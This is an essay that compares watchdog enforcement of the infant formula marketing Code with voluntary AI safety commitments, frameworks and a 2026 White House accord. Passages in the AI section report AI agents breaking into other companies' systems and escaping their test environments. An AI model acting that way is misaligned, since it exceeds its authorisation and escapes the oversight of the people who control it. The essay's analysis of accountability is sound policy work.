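# Can Watchdog Groups Enforce AI Companies' Voluntary Safety Promises? Lessons from the Infant Formula Code

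## What did the formula makers and the AI companies promise?

The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes (the Code) sets rules for how companies may advertise and distribute infant formula and other milks that replace breast milk. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted it in 1981 without penalties for violations. Since then, campaign groups, most of them in the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), have monitored how companies sell formula and published the breaches they found.

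Since 2023, frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety promises that are also mostly voluntary. Several non-governmental groups check those promises and publish what they find. The infant formula case provides four decades of evidence on what such pressure can achieve when the rule is not binding. No published study compares the two cases at length, so the parallels between them are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

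### The formula Code

Formula became a public health issue because of where companies sold it. Birth rates in rich countries fell in the 1960s and 1970s, and manufacturers looked for new customers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where many of those customers had little money and no clean water. A mother who mixed the powder with dirty water exposed her baby to diarrhoea, which kills infants. If she stretched an expensive tin by adding too much water, the baby slowly starved.

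The companies' sales methods made matters worse. They gave free samples to maternity wards and sent "milk nurses", saleswomen in nurses' uniforms, to advise new mothers. A woman's body makes milk in response to suckling, so a baby who spends the first weeks on free formula can leave the mother with little milk of her own when the samples run out, and she then has to buy formula.

In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet by the journalist Mike Muller that made these practices widely known. American campaigners began boycotting Nestlé, the largest seller, in 1977. Two years later WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, held a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners in Geneva. The meeting called for an international code, and some of the campaigners who attended founded IBFAN.

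The Assembly adopted the Code on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and three abstentions. In some fields the Assembly can pass regulations that bind every member state that does not opt out, but it adopted the Code as a recommendation, which is weaker. A government that wants the Code to bind companies has to write it into national law. By April 2020, 136 of WHO's 194 member states had enacted laws to implement at least some of the Code's provisions, according to the National Academies' *Description of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes* (2024).

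The Code does not ban formula. Its preamble recognises a "legitimate market" for it among mothers who do not breastfeed or do so only partly. The restrictions fall on marketing, and three of them give the flavour:

- Under Article 5, companies should not advertise formula to the general public. That rules out billboards, coupons and displays in shops.
- Companies should not give free samples to pregnant women or mothers, either directly or through a health worker.
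- Under Article 9, labels should carry no pictures of infants and nothing else that idealises formula. The National Academies give "closest formula to breastmilk" as an example of a claim that companies should not print.

Other provisions cover practices that no shopper would see. Article 8, for example, says that companies should not base the bonuses of their marketing staff on how much formula they sell. The Code treats such bonuses as just as improper as billboard advertising, but an outsider can't photograph them as they could a billboard, because the rules for calculating them are kept inside the company.

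The rules have also expanded through later Assembly resolutions and WHO guidance. In 2016, WHO guidance extended the Code to milks for children up to age three. In 2023, WHO added guidance against digital promotion, which nobody anticipated in 1981.

Article 11, on monitoring, puts governments in charge of applying the Code. Whatever governments do, manufacturers should regard themselves as "responsible for monitoring their marketing practices" and should bring their conduct into line at every level. Non-governmental organisations, professional groups and individuals have the task of "drawing the attention of manufacturers or distributors" to activities that are incompatible with the Code, and they should also inform the government. So when IBFAN reports a breach, it is doing something the Assembly asked for. But Article 11 gives these groups no right to inspect anything and no power to make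 a company answer.

The formula makers did not promise to follow the Code in 1981. Governments wrote it, and the manufacturers' trade association opposed it. Nestlé said in 1982 that it would apply the Code in developing countries, and other large manufacturers later published their own marketing policies, which were often narrower than the Code. A watchdog can therefore hold a company to two texts, the Code and the company's own version of it.

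### The AI companies' promises

In AI, the companies' promises came first. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. In addition, they committed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, research the risks to society, and use AI on large problems such as disease.

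An outsider can tell whether a company published a report with its model, but whether it "prioritized" research on societal risks is a matter of opinion. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then on the market. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments, and the document set no penalty for breaking them.

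The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu of China, Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The text sets out three outcomes: companies are to assess and manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments.

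The first outcome contains the main obligation. Each company commits to set thresholds in advance, at levels of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, and to test whether its models have reached them. If no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do this.

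Every signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Two of the eight numbered points matter most to a watchdog group. Under point VII, companies should be publicly transparent about how they carry out the rest, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides what falls under the exception, though it should still share what it holds back with "trusted actors", such as its home government. Under point VIII, companies should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. The possible outsiders listed include civil society, governments, academics and the public. But a company could satisfy point VIII by explaining that it involves none of them, whereas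 Article 11 of the Code at least gives campaigners a task.

A safety framework, the document that the Seoul signatories promised, is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The companies use various names for it, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) or Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). Most of them work in roughly the same way:

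1. The company names a dangerous capability. In the version of Anthropic's policy in force in late 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It tests its models for that capability, typically before release and at intervals during and after training. It usually reports results in a system card, a document that it publishes along with the model.
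3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, for instance stronger security around the weights or measures that stop users from getting at the dangerous capability.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or, under some frameworks, stops development.

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Fewer made the harder promises. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

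The wording also varies. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models that reach its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, outlined thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". A watchdog could in principle catch OpenAI breaking its commitment, although "sufficiently" leaves room for argument. It is hard to see what would count as a breach of xAI's wording. All twelve companies also provided for updating their own frameworks, so each can rewrite the rules that bind it. For the largest developers, the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required these developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

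The most recent promises followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a document with six of them: Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

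The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI rather than a term for a special class of machine.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four steps, which the document calls layers. Each company is to:

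1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls;
4. have an independent committee of the board receive the reports of all these people and see that the company acts on them.

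On paper this is a real advance on the 2023 commitments, because it provides for review by someone outside the company. But under the fourth step the auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish them. Watchdog groups have no part in the scheme unless a company hires one as its auditor. According to the text, the four steps together will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the public would have to take most of that on trust.

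There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and expected the pressure to come from inside the industry. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

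When the AI CEOs signed the pact, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early October he instead named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan noted that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. Ferguson does have legal powers as FTC chair, and the FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments.

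In early December the force got the companies to agree to dates, which the September document had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to hold" a board committee meeting on compliance. (The December list names SpaceX where reports in September named xAI; Musk runs both.) The dates are voluntary too, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, a company that hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December will clearly have broken its promise, and few of the earlier promises could be broken so clearly.

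### Five conditions for a watchdog

A watchdog group that wants to hold a company to promises like these needs both verification and enforcement. Verification means establishing whether the company kept its promise. Enforcement means imposing consequences for breaches that are serious enough to make companies keep their promises. Even conclusive proof of a breach may change nothing, though people often treat exposing a breach as the same as stopping it. Enforcement also depends on verification, because a government with the power to fine can't punish a breach it never learns about.

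Verification depends on a clear rule, a breach that outsiders can observe and a credible record of it. Enforcement depends on an audience with power over the company and on whether the company loses more from the breach than it gains. Suppose a formula company puts up a billboard beside a busy road, showing its brand of infant formula and a laughing baby.

The Code has a clear rule that companies should not advertise formula to the general public. The billboard breaks that rule, and anyone can see this without medical or legal training. If the Code only asked companies to advertise "responsibly", the company could defend the billboard for years.

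The billboard is about the easiest kind of breach to find, because the company built it for as many people as possible to see. If the company had instead tied its sales staff's bonuses to formula sales, it would have broken the same Code, but no passer-by would have known.

To report an advert credibly, a volunteer needs a photograph with the date, the place and the product. It must be good enough that the company cannot say the picture is ten years old or the billboard advertises a different milk.

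The photograph has to reach someone with power over the company, such as a health ministry with a law to apply or shoppers who will buy another brand. If it reaches only people who already dislike the company and never bought from it, the company will leave the billboard up.

To deter a company, a penalty has to cost it more than it gains from the violation. If the billboard brings in $50,000 of extra profit and the ministry fines the company $10,000, the company still comes out $40,000 ahead. Even a $100,000 fine may not be enough, because the company will also consider its chance of getting away with it. If only one billboard in four leads to a fine, the expected cost is $25,000, half of what the billboard earns, so the fine has to exceed $200,000 to make the billboard a bad investment. More volunteers with cameras would make fines more likely. If every second billboard led to a fine, anything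 over $100,000 would be enough.

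## How do volunteer groups catch breaches of the formula code?

The volunteer who photographs a billboard will probably send the picture to IBFAN, which by its own count links nearly 200 citizen groups in more than 100 countries. One of its offices, the International Code Documentation Centre (ICDC) in Penang, Malaysia, coordinates the monitoring and compiles the global reports. IBFAN's monitoring began before the Code was adopted. According to IBFAN-ICDC's *Code Monitoring Kit* (2019), a manual for volunteers and governments, many of the Code's provisions relied on evidence from IBFAN reports of 1979 to 1981.

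### From a radio advert to a published breach

The manual gives an invented example of a usable report. A volunteer in Manila hears a two-minute radio advert for Lactolac, an infant milk described as "the closest thing to breastmilk". The volunteer notes the station, date, time, manufacturer and exact words. The next day, the station's manager reveals that the company paid $2,500 to have the advert run ten times. The manual's example of a bad report describes a Manila station advertising baby milk in late January "with some nice music in the background". That report is unusable because it doesn't identify the company or product, or quote a claim.

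Even the good example has conflicting dates. The volunteer heard the advert on 28 January, but the manager said the ten broadcasts ran in the last week of November. A company's lawyer would challenge that discrepancy first.

The volunteer copies the details onto a standard form. ICDC has separate forms for shops, hospitals, labels, company materials, baby foods and interviews with mothers, plus a short one for the public. Each completed form has a reference such as MAL/JK/1001, which stands for Malaysia, a monitor with the initials JK, and the first copy of Form 1 that JK filled in. JK puts the same reference on every photograph, leaflet or label sent with the form, so ICDC can trace a claim back to its evidence. For a web page, the volunteer saves a screenshot, the address and the date of access, because the company can take the page down.

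Breaches are harder to catch in hospitals than on the radio, because they mostly happen between a sales representative and a doctor or nurse. ICDC recommends that volunteers work in pairs, so that one can talk while the other looks around for branded calendars and tins of free formula. It also advises them to leave the forms at home, accuse nobody, write up their notes afterwards and ask the same thing in more than one way. A nurse may say that the hospital gets no free formula, but answer differently when asked whether the company always collects its money after sending a bill. Some companies invoice a hospital on the understanding that it will never pay, so the free formula looks like a purchase on paper.

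An outsider would be unlikely to spot that trick, which is one reason ICDC likes to recruit health workers. ICDC also suggests that volunteers reassure hospital staff that they have come to survey the factors that affect breastfeeding, not to evaluate the hospital. That is true, and the volunteers keep the names of hospitals and informants out of their reports. But it omits that they are collecting evidence against the hospital's suppliers, which the staff might have wanted to know.

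Someone then has to decide whether the Code covers the product and which provision, if any, the company breached. The decision can depend on a couple of words. On a jar of baby food, the age "as of 6 months" is acceptable, but "as of the 6th month" is a violation, because a baby's sixth month begins the day after it turns five months old, when WHO still recommends nothing but breast milk. National coordinators or committees review the doubtful cases. ICDC wants volunteers to apply the spirit of the Code as well as its letter, for example by recording a leaflet that prints the required text on breastfeeding too small to read easily. A company can dispute a judgement like that much more easily than a report of a billboard.

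After these checks, ICDC publishes the breaches and names the companies. IBFAN-ICDC's *Breaking the Rules, Stretching the Rules* (2017) is the eleventh edition of its global report and appears to be the latest. Volunteers submitted evidence through an online form or phone app, and ICDC rejected entries without sufficient proof, leaving 792 violations by 28 companies in 79 countries. In *Overview* (2017), a summary for ICDC, Constance Ching adds that the entries date from June 2014 to June 2017 and that all were legally vetted.

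Some of Ching's examples are about as plain as the billboard, such as the huge adverts for Cow & Gate toddler milk that lined the walkways of metro stations in Hong Kong. Others need more explanation. In India, follow-up and growing-up milks in the Nan Pro range were labelled "Follow-Up Formula - Complementary Food". Complementary foods are the solids and other foods that babies eat alongside breast milk. Companies may promote these foods under strict conditions, but they may not promote milks for children under three at all. She compares the label to selling alcohol as water in a place that bans alcohol.

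In Australia, Nestlé worked with a marketing firm that gave 27,000 mothers samples of Cerelac, a baby cereal, and asked them to post pictures of it under a hashtag. The mothers made 2,614 Instagram posts. Cerelac is a complementary food, so Nestlé would have a stronger defence here than for the Indian labels. The second half of the report's title, "stretching the rules", describes this kind of conduct.

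Campaigners both gather and vet this evidence, so a sceptic may wonder how much of it is true. *The Boycott Book*, a history by the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action (WABA), reports that Nestlé, in its reply to the 1994 edition, admitted the practices IBFAN had described in 91 cases of baby milk marketing and 64 of baby food marketing, and tried to justify them. For instance, it defended a chauffeur-driven vehicle for health workers in the Philippines as a normal courtesy. WABA is on the campaigners' side too, but if its figures are right, Nestlé and IBFAN agreed on the facts in 155 cases and argued about whether the conduct was wrong.

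### Why the count is not a rate

The figure of 792 does not measure how badly the industry behaves, and ICDC doesn't claim that it does. In its manual, ICDC describes a method that "does not measure prevalence", and it encourages volunteers to go where they know companies are breaking the rules. This is a sensible way to catch companies, but it can't be used to estimate how often they offend. The count also depends on how many volunteers are looking. If fifty volunteers in one country report forty breaches and two volunteers in another report four, the second country may well have more breaches.

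Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because the published figures count different things. The 2004 edition drew on 3,000 reports that IBFAN received from 69 countries, according to WABA. The 2017 figure of 792 counts only the violations that ICDC published after vetting, so the apparent drop of nearly three quarters doesn't show that violations fell.

The number of breaches found depends heavily on who is looking and how. *Regulation of baby food marketing in Thailand* reports 2,856 breaches of the Code in that country alone, more than three and a half times as many as ICDC published for the whole world. Media advertising made up the largest share of the Thai breaches, at about 36%.

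ICDC calls its findings the tip of the iceberg, and volunteers surely do miss most breaches. In its manual, ICDC goes further and argues that monitors who find one violation can assume the same thing is happening many times over elsewhere. This is a fair assumption for labels, since a company normally prints the same label for every tin it sells in a country. It is much weaker for a sales representative who hands out samples in one clinic, because the company can blame that person and a single report won't prove otherwise.

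### Surveys that measure how common breaches are

To measure how common breaches are, researchers have to choose clinics and mothers without knowing what they will find, and report the people who saw no breach as well as those who saw one. The Interagency Group on Breastfeeding Monitoring, a coalition of 27 British church, academic and development organisations, commissioned such a survey in Bangladesh, Poland, South Africa and Thailand. Between August and October 1996, interviewers questioned mothers and health workers at randomly selected health facilities in one city in each country. The coalition published the results as *Cracking the Code*, and Anna Taylor reported them in the medical journal *BMJ* in 1998.

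The Independent reported that 97 of 370 mothers in Bangkok (26%) had received free samples, compared with one of 385 in Bangladesh. It also reported that in some places half of the health facilities had received free samples for which they had no research or professional use, that as many as one in five health workers had accepted gifts from the companies, and that 56% of the facilities in Warsaw had company information that broke the Code.

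The survey found that free samples were about a hundred times as common in Bangkok as in Bangladesh. An IBFAN volunteer who photographed one sample in each country would have missed this difference, because the two photographs would have looked equally damning. Bangladesh was the only one of the four countries with a law on formula marketing, which may explain the gap. But it was also the poorest of the four, and so a less attractive place to hand out samples.

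Nestlé first objected to the people behind the survey. According to WABA, on the day the coalition launched its report, a Nestlé spokesperson who had not yet seen a copy rejected "reproaches from self-appointed groups" on BBC radio. The coalition was self-appointed, but that doesn't affect whether 97 mothers in Bangkok received samples. A week later, the company said, "We take this report seriously."

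UNICEF took the survey as vindication of IBFAN's monitoring, according to *How long will Nestlé ignore infant code?* (Marketing Week, 1999), a letter from the British campaign group Baby Milk Action. That is reasonable for the kinds of breach IBFAN had reported, since separate researchers using a different method found the same practices. But the survey could not vindicate IBFAN's totals, because IBFAN had never estimated a rate.

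One of the coalition's own conclusions also needs care. In all four countries, bottle-feeding was more common where more mothers had received negative information about breastfeeding that carried a company's name. The companies may have put those mothers off breastfeeding, but mothers who were already using bottles may also have received more of the companies' leaflets or remembered them better.

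In 2014 WHO and UNICEF set up NetCode, a monitoring network that includes IBFAN and seven other non-governmental organisations. NetCode standardised this sort of survey by publishing one protocol for continual monitoring and another for periodic assessments. *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) describes the periodic version. Researchers pick 33 health facilities at random and interview five mothers of babies under six months and five mothers of older children up to 23 months at each one, for a total of 330 mothers. They also interview health workers, inspect shops and labels, and check television and the internet for adverts.

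The protocol calls for 330 mothers in order to measure a practice that affects about one mother in ten, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. If the researchers could pick every mother independently, they would need 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.05², or about 138. But mothers who use the same clinic tend to have similar experiences, since a sales representative who visits it may reach all of them. The protocol therefore assumes that the sample has to be twice as large, about 277, and 330 leaves some room to spare. If 33 of the 330 mothers report a free sample of formula, the true share is probably between 5% and 15%. Volunteers' photographs can't be used to estimate that share, however many they take.

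Lutter and colleagues combined the results of eight such assessments, which covered 3,124 mothers, 862 health workers, 389 shops and pharmacies and 1,206 labels and inserts. The differences between countries are large:

| Country | Mothers who had met a promotion in the past six months | Health workers whom a company had contacted at a health facility in the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 87% | 43% |
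| Mexico | 84% | 19% |
| Thailand | 83% | 15% |
| Ecuador | 82% | 20% |
| Panama | 71% | 53% |
| Philippines | 44% | 3% |
| Uruguay | 42% | 14% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 2% |
| All eight | 64% | 21% |

Across all eight countries, 7% of mothers had received a free sample of a milk product and 14% had received a gift. Researchers found promotions in 63% of the shops. The share was over 90% in Mexico, Panama, Thailand and Uruguay, but they found none in shops in Nigeria and the Philippines. Yet 44% of Filipino mothers had seen or heard a promotion somewhere, which inspecting only the shops would have missed.

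The countries with the strongest laws generally had the fewest violations, though with only eight countries the relationship was not statistically significant. The teams also departed from the protocol. In Chile they left out private clinics, and in Nigeria, the Philippines and Thailand, the research firm Westat used shortened questionnaires under a contract with the Access to Nutrition Foundation, which assesses food companies. The shorter questionnaires probably don't explain the good results in Nigeria and the Philippines, because Westat also used them in Thailand, where 83% of mothers reported promotions.

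Survey percentages are hard to use against a particular company, however. Lutter and colleagues report their results by country, so a finding that 64% of mothers have encountered a promotion doesn't show which companies were responsible. A photograph of an advert in a Hong Kong metro station does show the brand. Campaigners need the photograph to accuse Cow & Gate, and the survey to respond when the company says it was an isolated case.

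*Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing* (Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) identified 153 eligible studies published since 1981, from at least 95 countries. Ching is a co-author, so the campaigners and the researchers overlap somewhat.

### Monitoring online marketing

Volunteers who once had to visit shops and leaf through magazines can now do some of this work at home by searching for a brand name online. For IBFAN Asia's *Monitoring of the Code in 11 Countries of Asia* (2018), trained volunteers took what the organisation calls a "snapshot" of product labels and online shops. They aimed to identify violations and the main trends, and did not try to estimate a violation rate.

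IBFAN tried something similar on a larger scale between 13 December 2024 and 12 January 2025. Members in 31 countries searched from their own computers and phones for promotions of formula, bottles, teats and baby foods. They took a screenshot of each one they found and filled in a Google form, available in four languages. *Look What They Are Still Doing* (Rea, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 266 records.

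Social media accounted for 57% of the records and websites for 28%. Half of the social media cases were on Instagram, 38% on Facebook and 3% on TikTok. Formula for babies under six months was the most common product, at 29%.

These percentages describe what a group of campaigners came across in a month, which may differ a good deal from what the companies were doing. The low figure for TikTok, for example, could mean that formula companies seldom advertise there or that IBFAN's members seldom use it. Rea and colleagues acknowledge that few of the countries were in Africa, Asia or Europe. They also limited the search to products for a baby's first year, which left out growing-up milks, the products that most often broke the Code in the Thai survey. The number of records was also small, at 266, or about five for each of the 54 people credited in the report.

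Still, the exercise needed little more than a form and some spare time, and it produced dated screenshots from 31 countries. The method works well enough for showing that companies promote these products online.

Adverts that only their targets can see are harder to detect. A platform can show a formula advert only to a woman it has identified as pregnant. Lutter and colleagues point out that traditional monitoring cannot catch such messages, so they believe their own figures understate online promotion. ICDC responds by recruiting mothers and health workers who know the Code and can report what appears on their own phones.

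Software might help with the volume. The Global Breastfeeding Collective, a partnership led by UNICEF and WHO, lists a "Virtual Violations Detector" called VIVID and a digital form for reporting breaches among its resources. A 2024 review by Topothai and colleagues suggested that technology could help with monitoring in countries with few staff, according to UNICEF UK's *Research on Marketing and the Code*.

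Published results from the automated tools are hard to find, so it is unclear how many real breaches the tools catch or how many false alarms they raise. A program that scans public pages would miss the pregnant woman's advert, just as a volunteer would. If software led to ten times as many reports, that would not mean companies were breaching the code ten times as often.

### Staff, training and money

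For a national exercise, ICDC recommends one coordinator who knows the Code well and a team of 10 to 15 monitors. It advises against more because a larger team is harder to guide and more likely to leak its plans. The monitors should cover at least two urban and two rural areas. In each urban area they visit five hospitals, five private clinics and five shops, which makes 30 visits for two urban areas. The first project should last three to six months and be repeated every year. ICDC would prefer continuous monitoring, though, because if monitors always come at the same time of year, companies learn to behave during that period.

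The monitors need no special qualifications. ICDC expects the coordinator to brief them on the Code and take them through the forms, and it regards volunteers as the best monitors. For the Asian project, it trained people from the 11 countries at two workshops, in Jakarta in 2014 and New Delhi in 2016. Amateurs can do this work because most of the rules are simple enough to learn in a short course. A short course probably could not prepare anyone to judge whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced a model's risks, so a similar group for AI would likely have to rely much more on specialists.

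ICDC's manual lists a project's expenses but gives no amounts: a coordinator for the length of the project, some compensation for part-time monitors, travel and meals, meetings, and publication of the report. A NetCode assessment needs considerably more, including people to interview hundreds of mothers, a random sample of clinics and approval from an ethics committee. National health ministries ran or approved five of the eight assessments that Lutter and colleagues analysed, with technical support from UN agencies.

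ICDC suggests UNICEF, WHO and aid organisations as possible funders for the volunteer projects. It rules out only the companies, because their money would destroy the credibility of the results. According to WABA, Nestlé in Brazil offered to sponsor IBFAN's 1998 report when it was published.

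## What did reporting the breaches achieve?

IBFAN can't fine companies, so its reports matter only if someone with more power acts on them. Shoppers, governments, courts and the World Health Assembly have all done so at times. It is harder to tell how much the reports themselves achieved, because the people who wrote them were often also organising boycotts and lobbying ministers.

### The Nestlé boycott

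The boycott that American campaigners began in 1977 is the best evidence that consumer pressure can work. Nestlé did not sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so the boycotters gave up its other products. The tactics recommended in WABA's history include concentrating on Nescafé, which was Nestlé's best-known product and easy to replace, seeking endorsements from religious bodies, raising breaches at shareholders' meetings, and creating enough bad publicity that Nestlé would have to spend money on its image. The boycott let American coffee drinkers put a little pressure on Nestlé, which mothers in poor countries who had been misled about formula could hardly do themselves.

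The campaigners also pressed for Senate hearings, which Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee opened in May 1978, and groups in Canada and Australia joined the boycott in the same period, according to WABA. After the Geneva meeting of 1979, the industry voluntarily agreed to follow the meeting's recommendations. A few months later, in early 1980, Nestlé and three large American manufacturers withdrew that pledge at hearings in the House of Representatives, which Nestlé attended only under threat of a subpoena.

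Nestlé made concessions, such as setting up a commission in 1982 to examine complaints about its marketing, but it also fought the boycott. According to Commons Library, an online archive for activists, an American think tank called the boycotters "Marxists marching under the banner of Christ", and the Washington Post later revealed that Nestlé had given the think tank $25,000. The archive also reports that the boycott eventually spread to ten countries.

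The two sides settled in January 1984, after six weeks of secret talks. Clarkson (1984), in *The Taming of Nestle*, reports that boycott leaders called the company's concessions "stunning", and that one of the organisers, Doug Johnson, ate a Nestlé chocolate bar with a company executive to mark the occasion. Nestlé agreed to follow the Code in developing countries. (WABA describes the agreement as covering everywhere except Western Europe, which is rather broader.)

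The boycotters suspended the boycott for six months of monitoring, according to Multinational Monitor's *Nestle boycott suspended* (1984). They ended it that October. This is about the clearest case of monitoring backed by a penalty, because the campaigners could have resumed the boycott if they had found Nestlé breaking the agreement. The General Council's *Termination of the Nestle Boycott* (1984), a resolution by a Canadian church body that had backed the boycott, called Nestlé "the industry leader in compliance". After years of campaigning, the church had some reason to declare victory, but it had no obvious reason to flatter Nestlé.

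There is little public evidence that the boycott reduced Nestlé's sales. The company's willingness to negotiate suggests that the boycott hurt it, though perhaps mostly by damaging its reputation and taking up its executives' time.

The Nestlé boycott began two years before IBFAN existed and drew on journalism such as *The Baby Killer*, so monitoring didn't start it. Monitoring became more important after 1981, when the Code gave campaigners a specific text to demand that Nestlé follow. The boycott gave Nestlé much of its reason to agree, but without monitoring, campaigners would have had trouble telling whether it had kept the agreement.

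Companies were still giving hospitals free and cheap formula, and in December 1985 a committee of experts convened by WHO and UNICEF called for an end to the practice. Campaigners resumed the boycott in 1988, accusing Nestlé of continuing it. The second boycott has never led to a settlement like the one that ended the first.

Nestlé's written policy did become relatively strict. Save the Children's *Don't Push It* (2018) examined six large manufacturers and found that Nestlé and Danone had the most extensive policies, though all six broke the Code in practice. Danone had never faced a boycott on the scale of Nestlé's, so boycotts can't fully explain strict policies. Investor indexes that score companies on their marketing rules may also have had some influence. A company can loosen its policy once attention moves elsewhere. Baby Milk Action accused Nestlé of quietly doing this in July 2010,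 according to NutraIngredients' *Nestlé silent on alleged Indian law violations but defends breast-milk substitutes marketing* (2012).

### India's law and the case against Nestlé

In most countries, a campaigner who photographs an illegal advert can only send it to an official and hope. India gives some campaigners a way into court. Its Infant Milk Substitutes Act came into force in August 1993, and the official text, India Code's *The Infant Milk Substitutes, Feeding Bottles and Infant Foods* (1992), sets out how a case begins:

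1. Apart from police cases, a court can take up a breach only if it receives a written complaint from a food safety officer, another authorised official or a voluntary organisation that the government has named for the purpose.
2. If the complaint comes from a voluntary organisation and the court issues a summons or warrant, the public prosecutor takes over the case, so the organisation doesn't have to run a criminal trial.
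3. If the organisation acted in good faith, nobody can sue or prosecute it for what it did under the Act.

A similar law on AI would let a named non-profit take a developer to court for breaking its own safety framework.

The Act's prison terms might worry an executive much more than its fines. The maximum fine for advertising formula is 5,000 rupees, or less than $60, which a company that earned $50,000 from a billboard would hardly notice. But the court can also send people to prison for up to three years, and a manager who was in charge when the company broke the law is liable unless he or she can prove ignorance or due diligence. For labelling offences, the Act sets a minimum sentence of six months, which a court can cut to three months for special reasons.

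The government named four organisations. One of them, the Association for Consumer Action on Safety and Health (ACASH), had helped draft the Act, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Nestlé in the dock for 17-year-old complaint on flouting infant formula labelling* (2012). On 30 November 1994, ACASH used its new power against Nestlé over the labels on Lactogen formula and Cerelac baby food.

*Nestle India Ltd. vs State Of Delhi & Anr* (Kaur, 2014), the judgment that ended the case, lists the allegations. The tins said "breast milk is best for your baby", but the Act required "mother's milk is best for your baby". ACASH also complained that the notice was not in Hindi, that the letters were under 5 mm high, and that the label said "from 4 months of age" instead of "after the age of 4 months".

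A magistrate took up the complaint in January 1995. That December, Nestlé went to the Delhi High Court and argued that it could not obey both the Act and the older food safety rules, because their labelling requirements conflicted. Nestlé had strong evidence, because the government's own health directorate had written to food authorities in March 1994, admitting the conflict and suggesting that they avoid harassing manufacturers who broke one law by following the other. The government did not resolve the conflict until September 1997.

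Campaigners told FoodNavigator-Asia that Nestlé had deliberately delayed the case and that the court had at one point lost their evidence. The trial court did not charge Nestlé until December 2011. In May 2013 the High Court accepted Nestlé's argument, on the principle that the law does not compel anyone to do the impossible. It noted that the government had approved the labels and regarded "breast milk" and "mother's milk" as interchangeable. ACASH appealed to the Supreme Court and then withdrew the appeal. In March 2014, more than nineteen years after the complaint, Justice Indermeet Kaur quashed the charge.

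ACASH had printed labels as evidence, a criminal law and the right to go to court, which is nearly everything a watchdog could want. It lost because the government had left two sets of rules in conflict. An AI company facing conflicting disclosure laws could try the same defence. ACASH also deserves little credit for the corrected rules, since the health directorate had promised to fix them eight months before the complaint.

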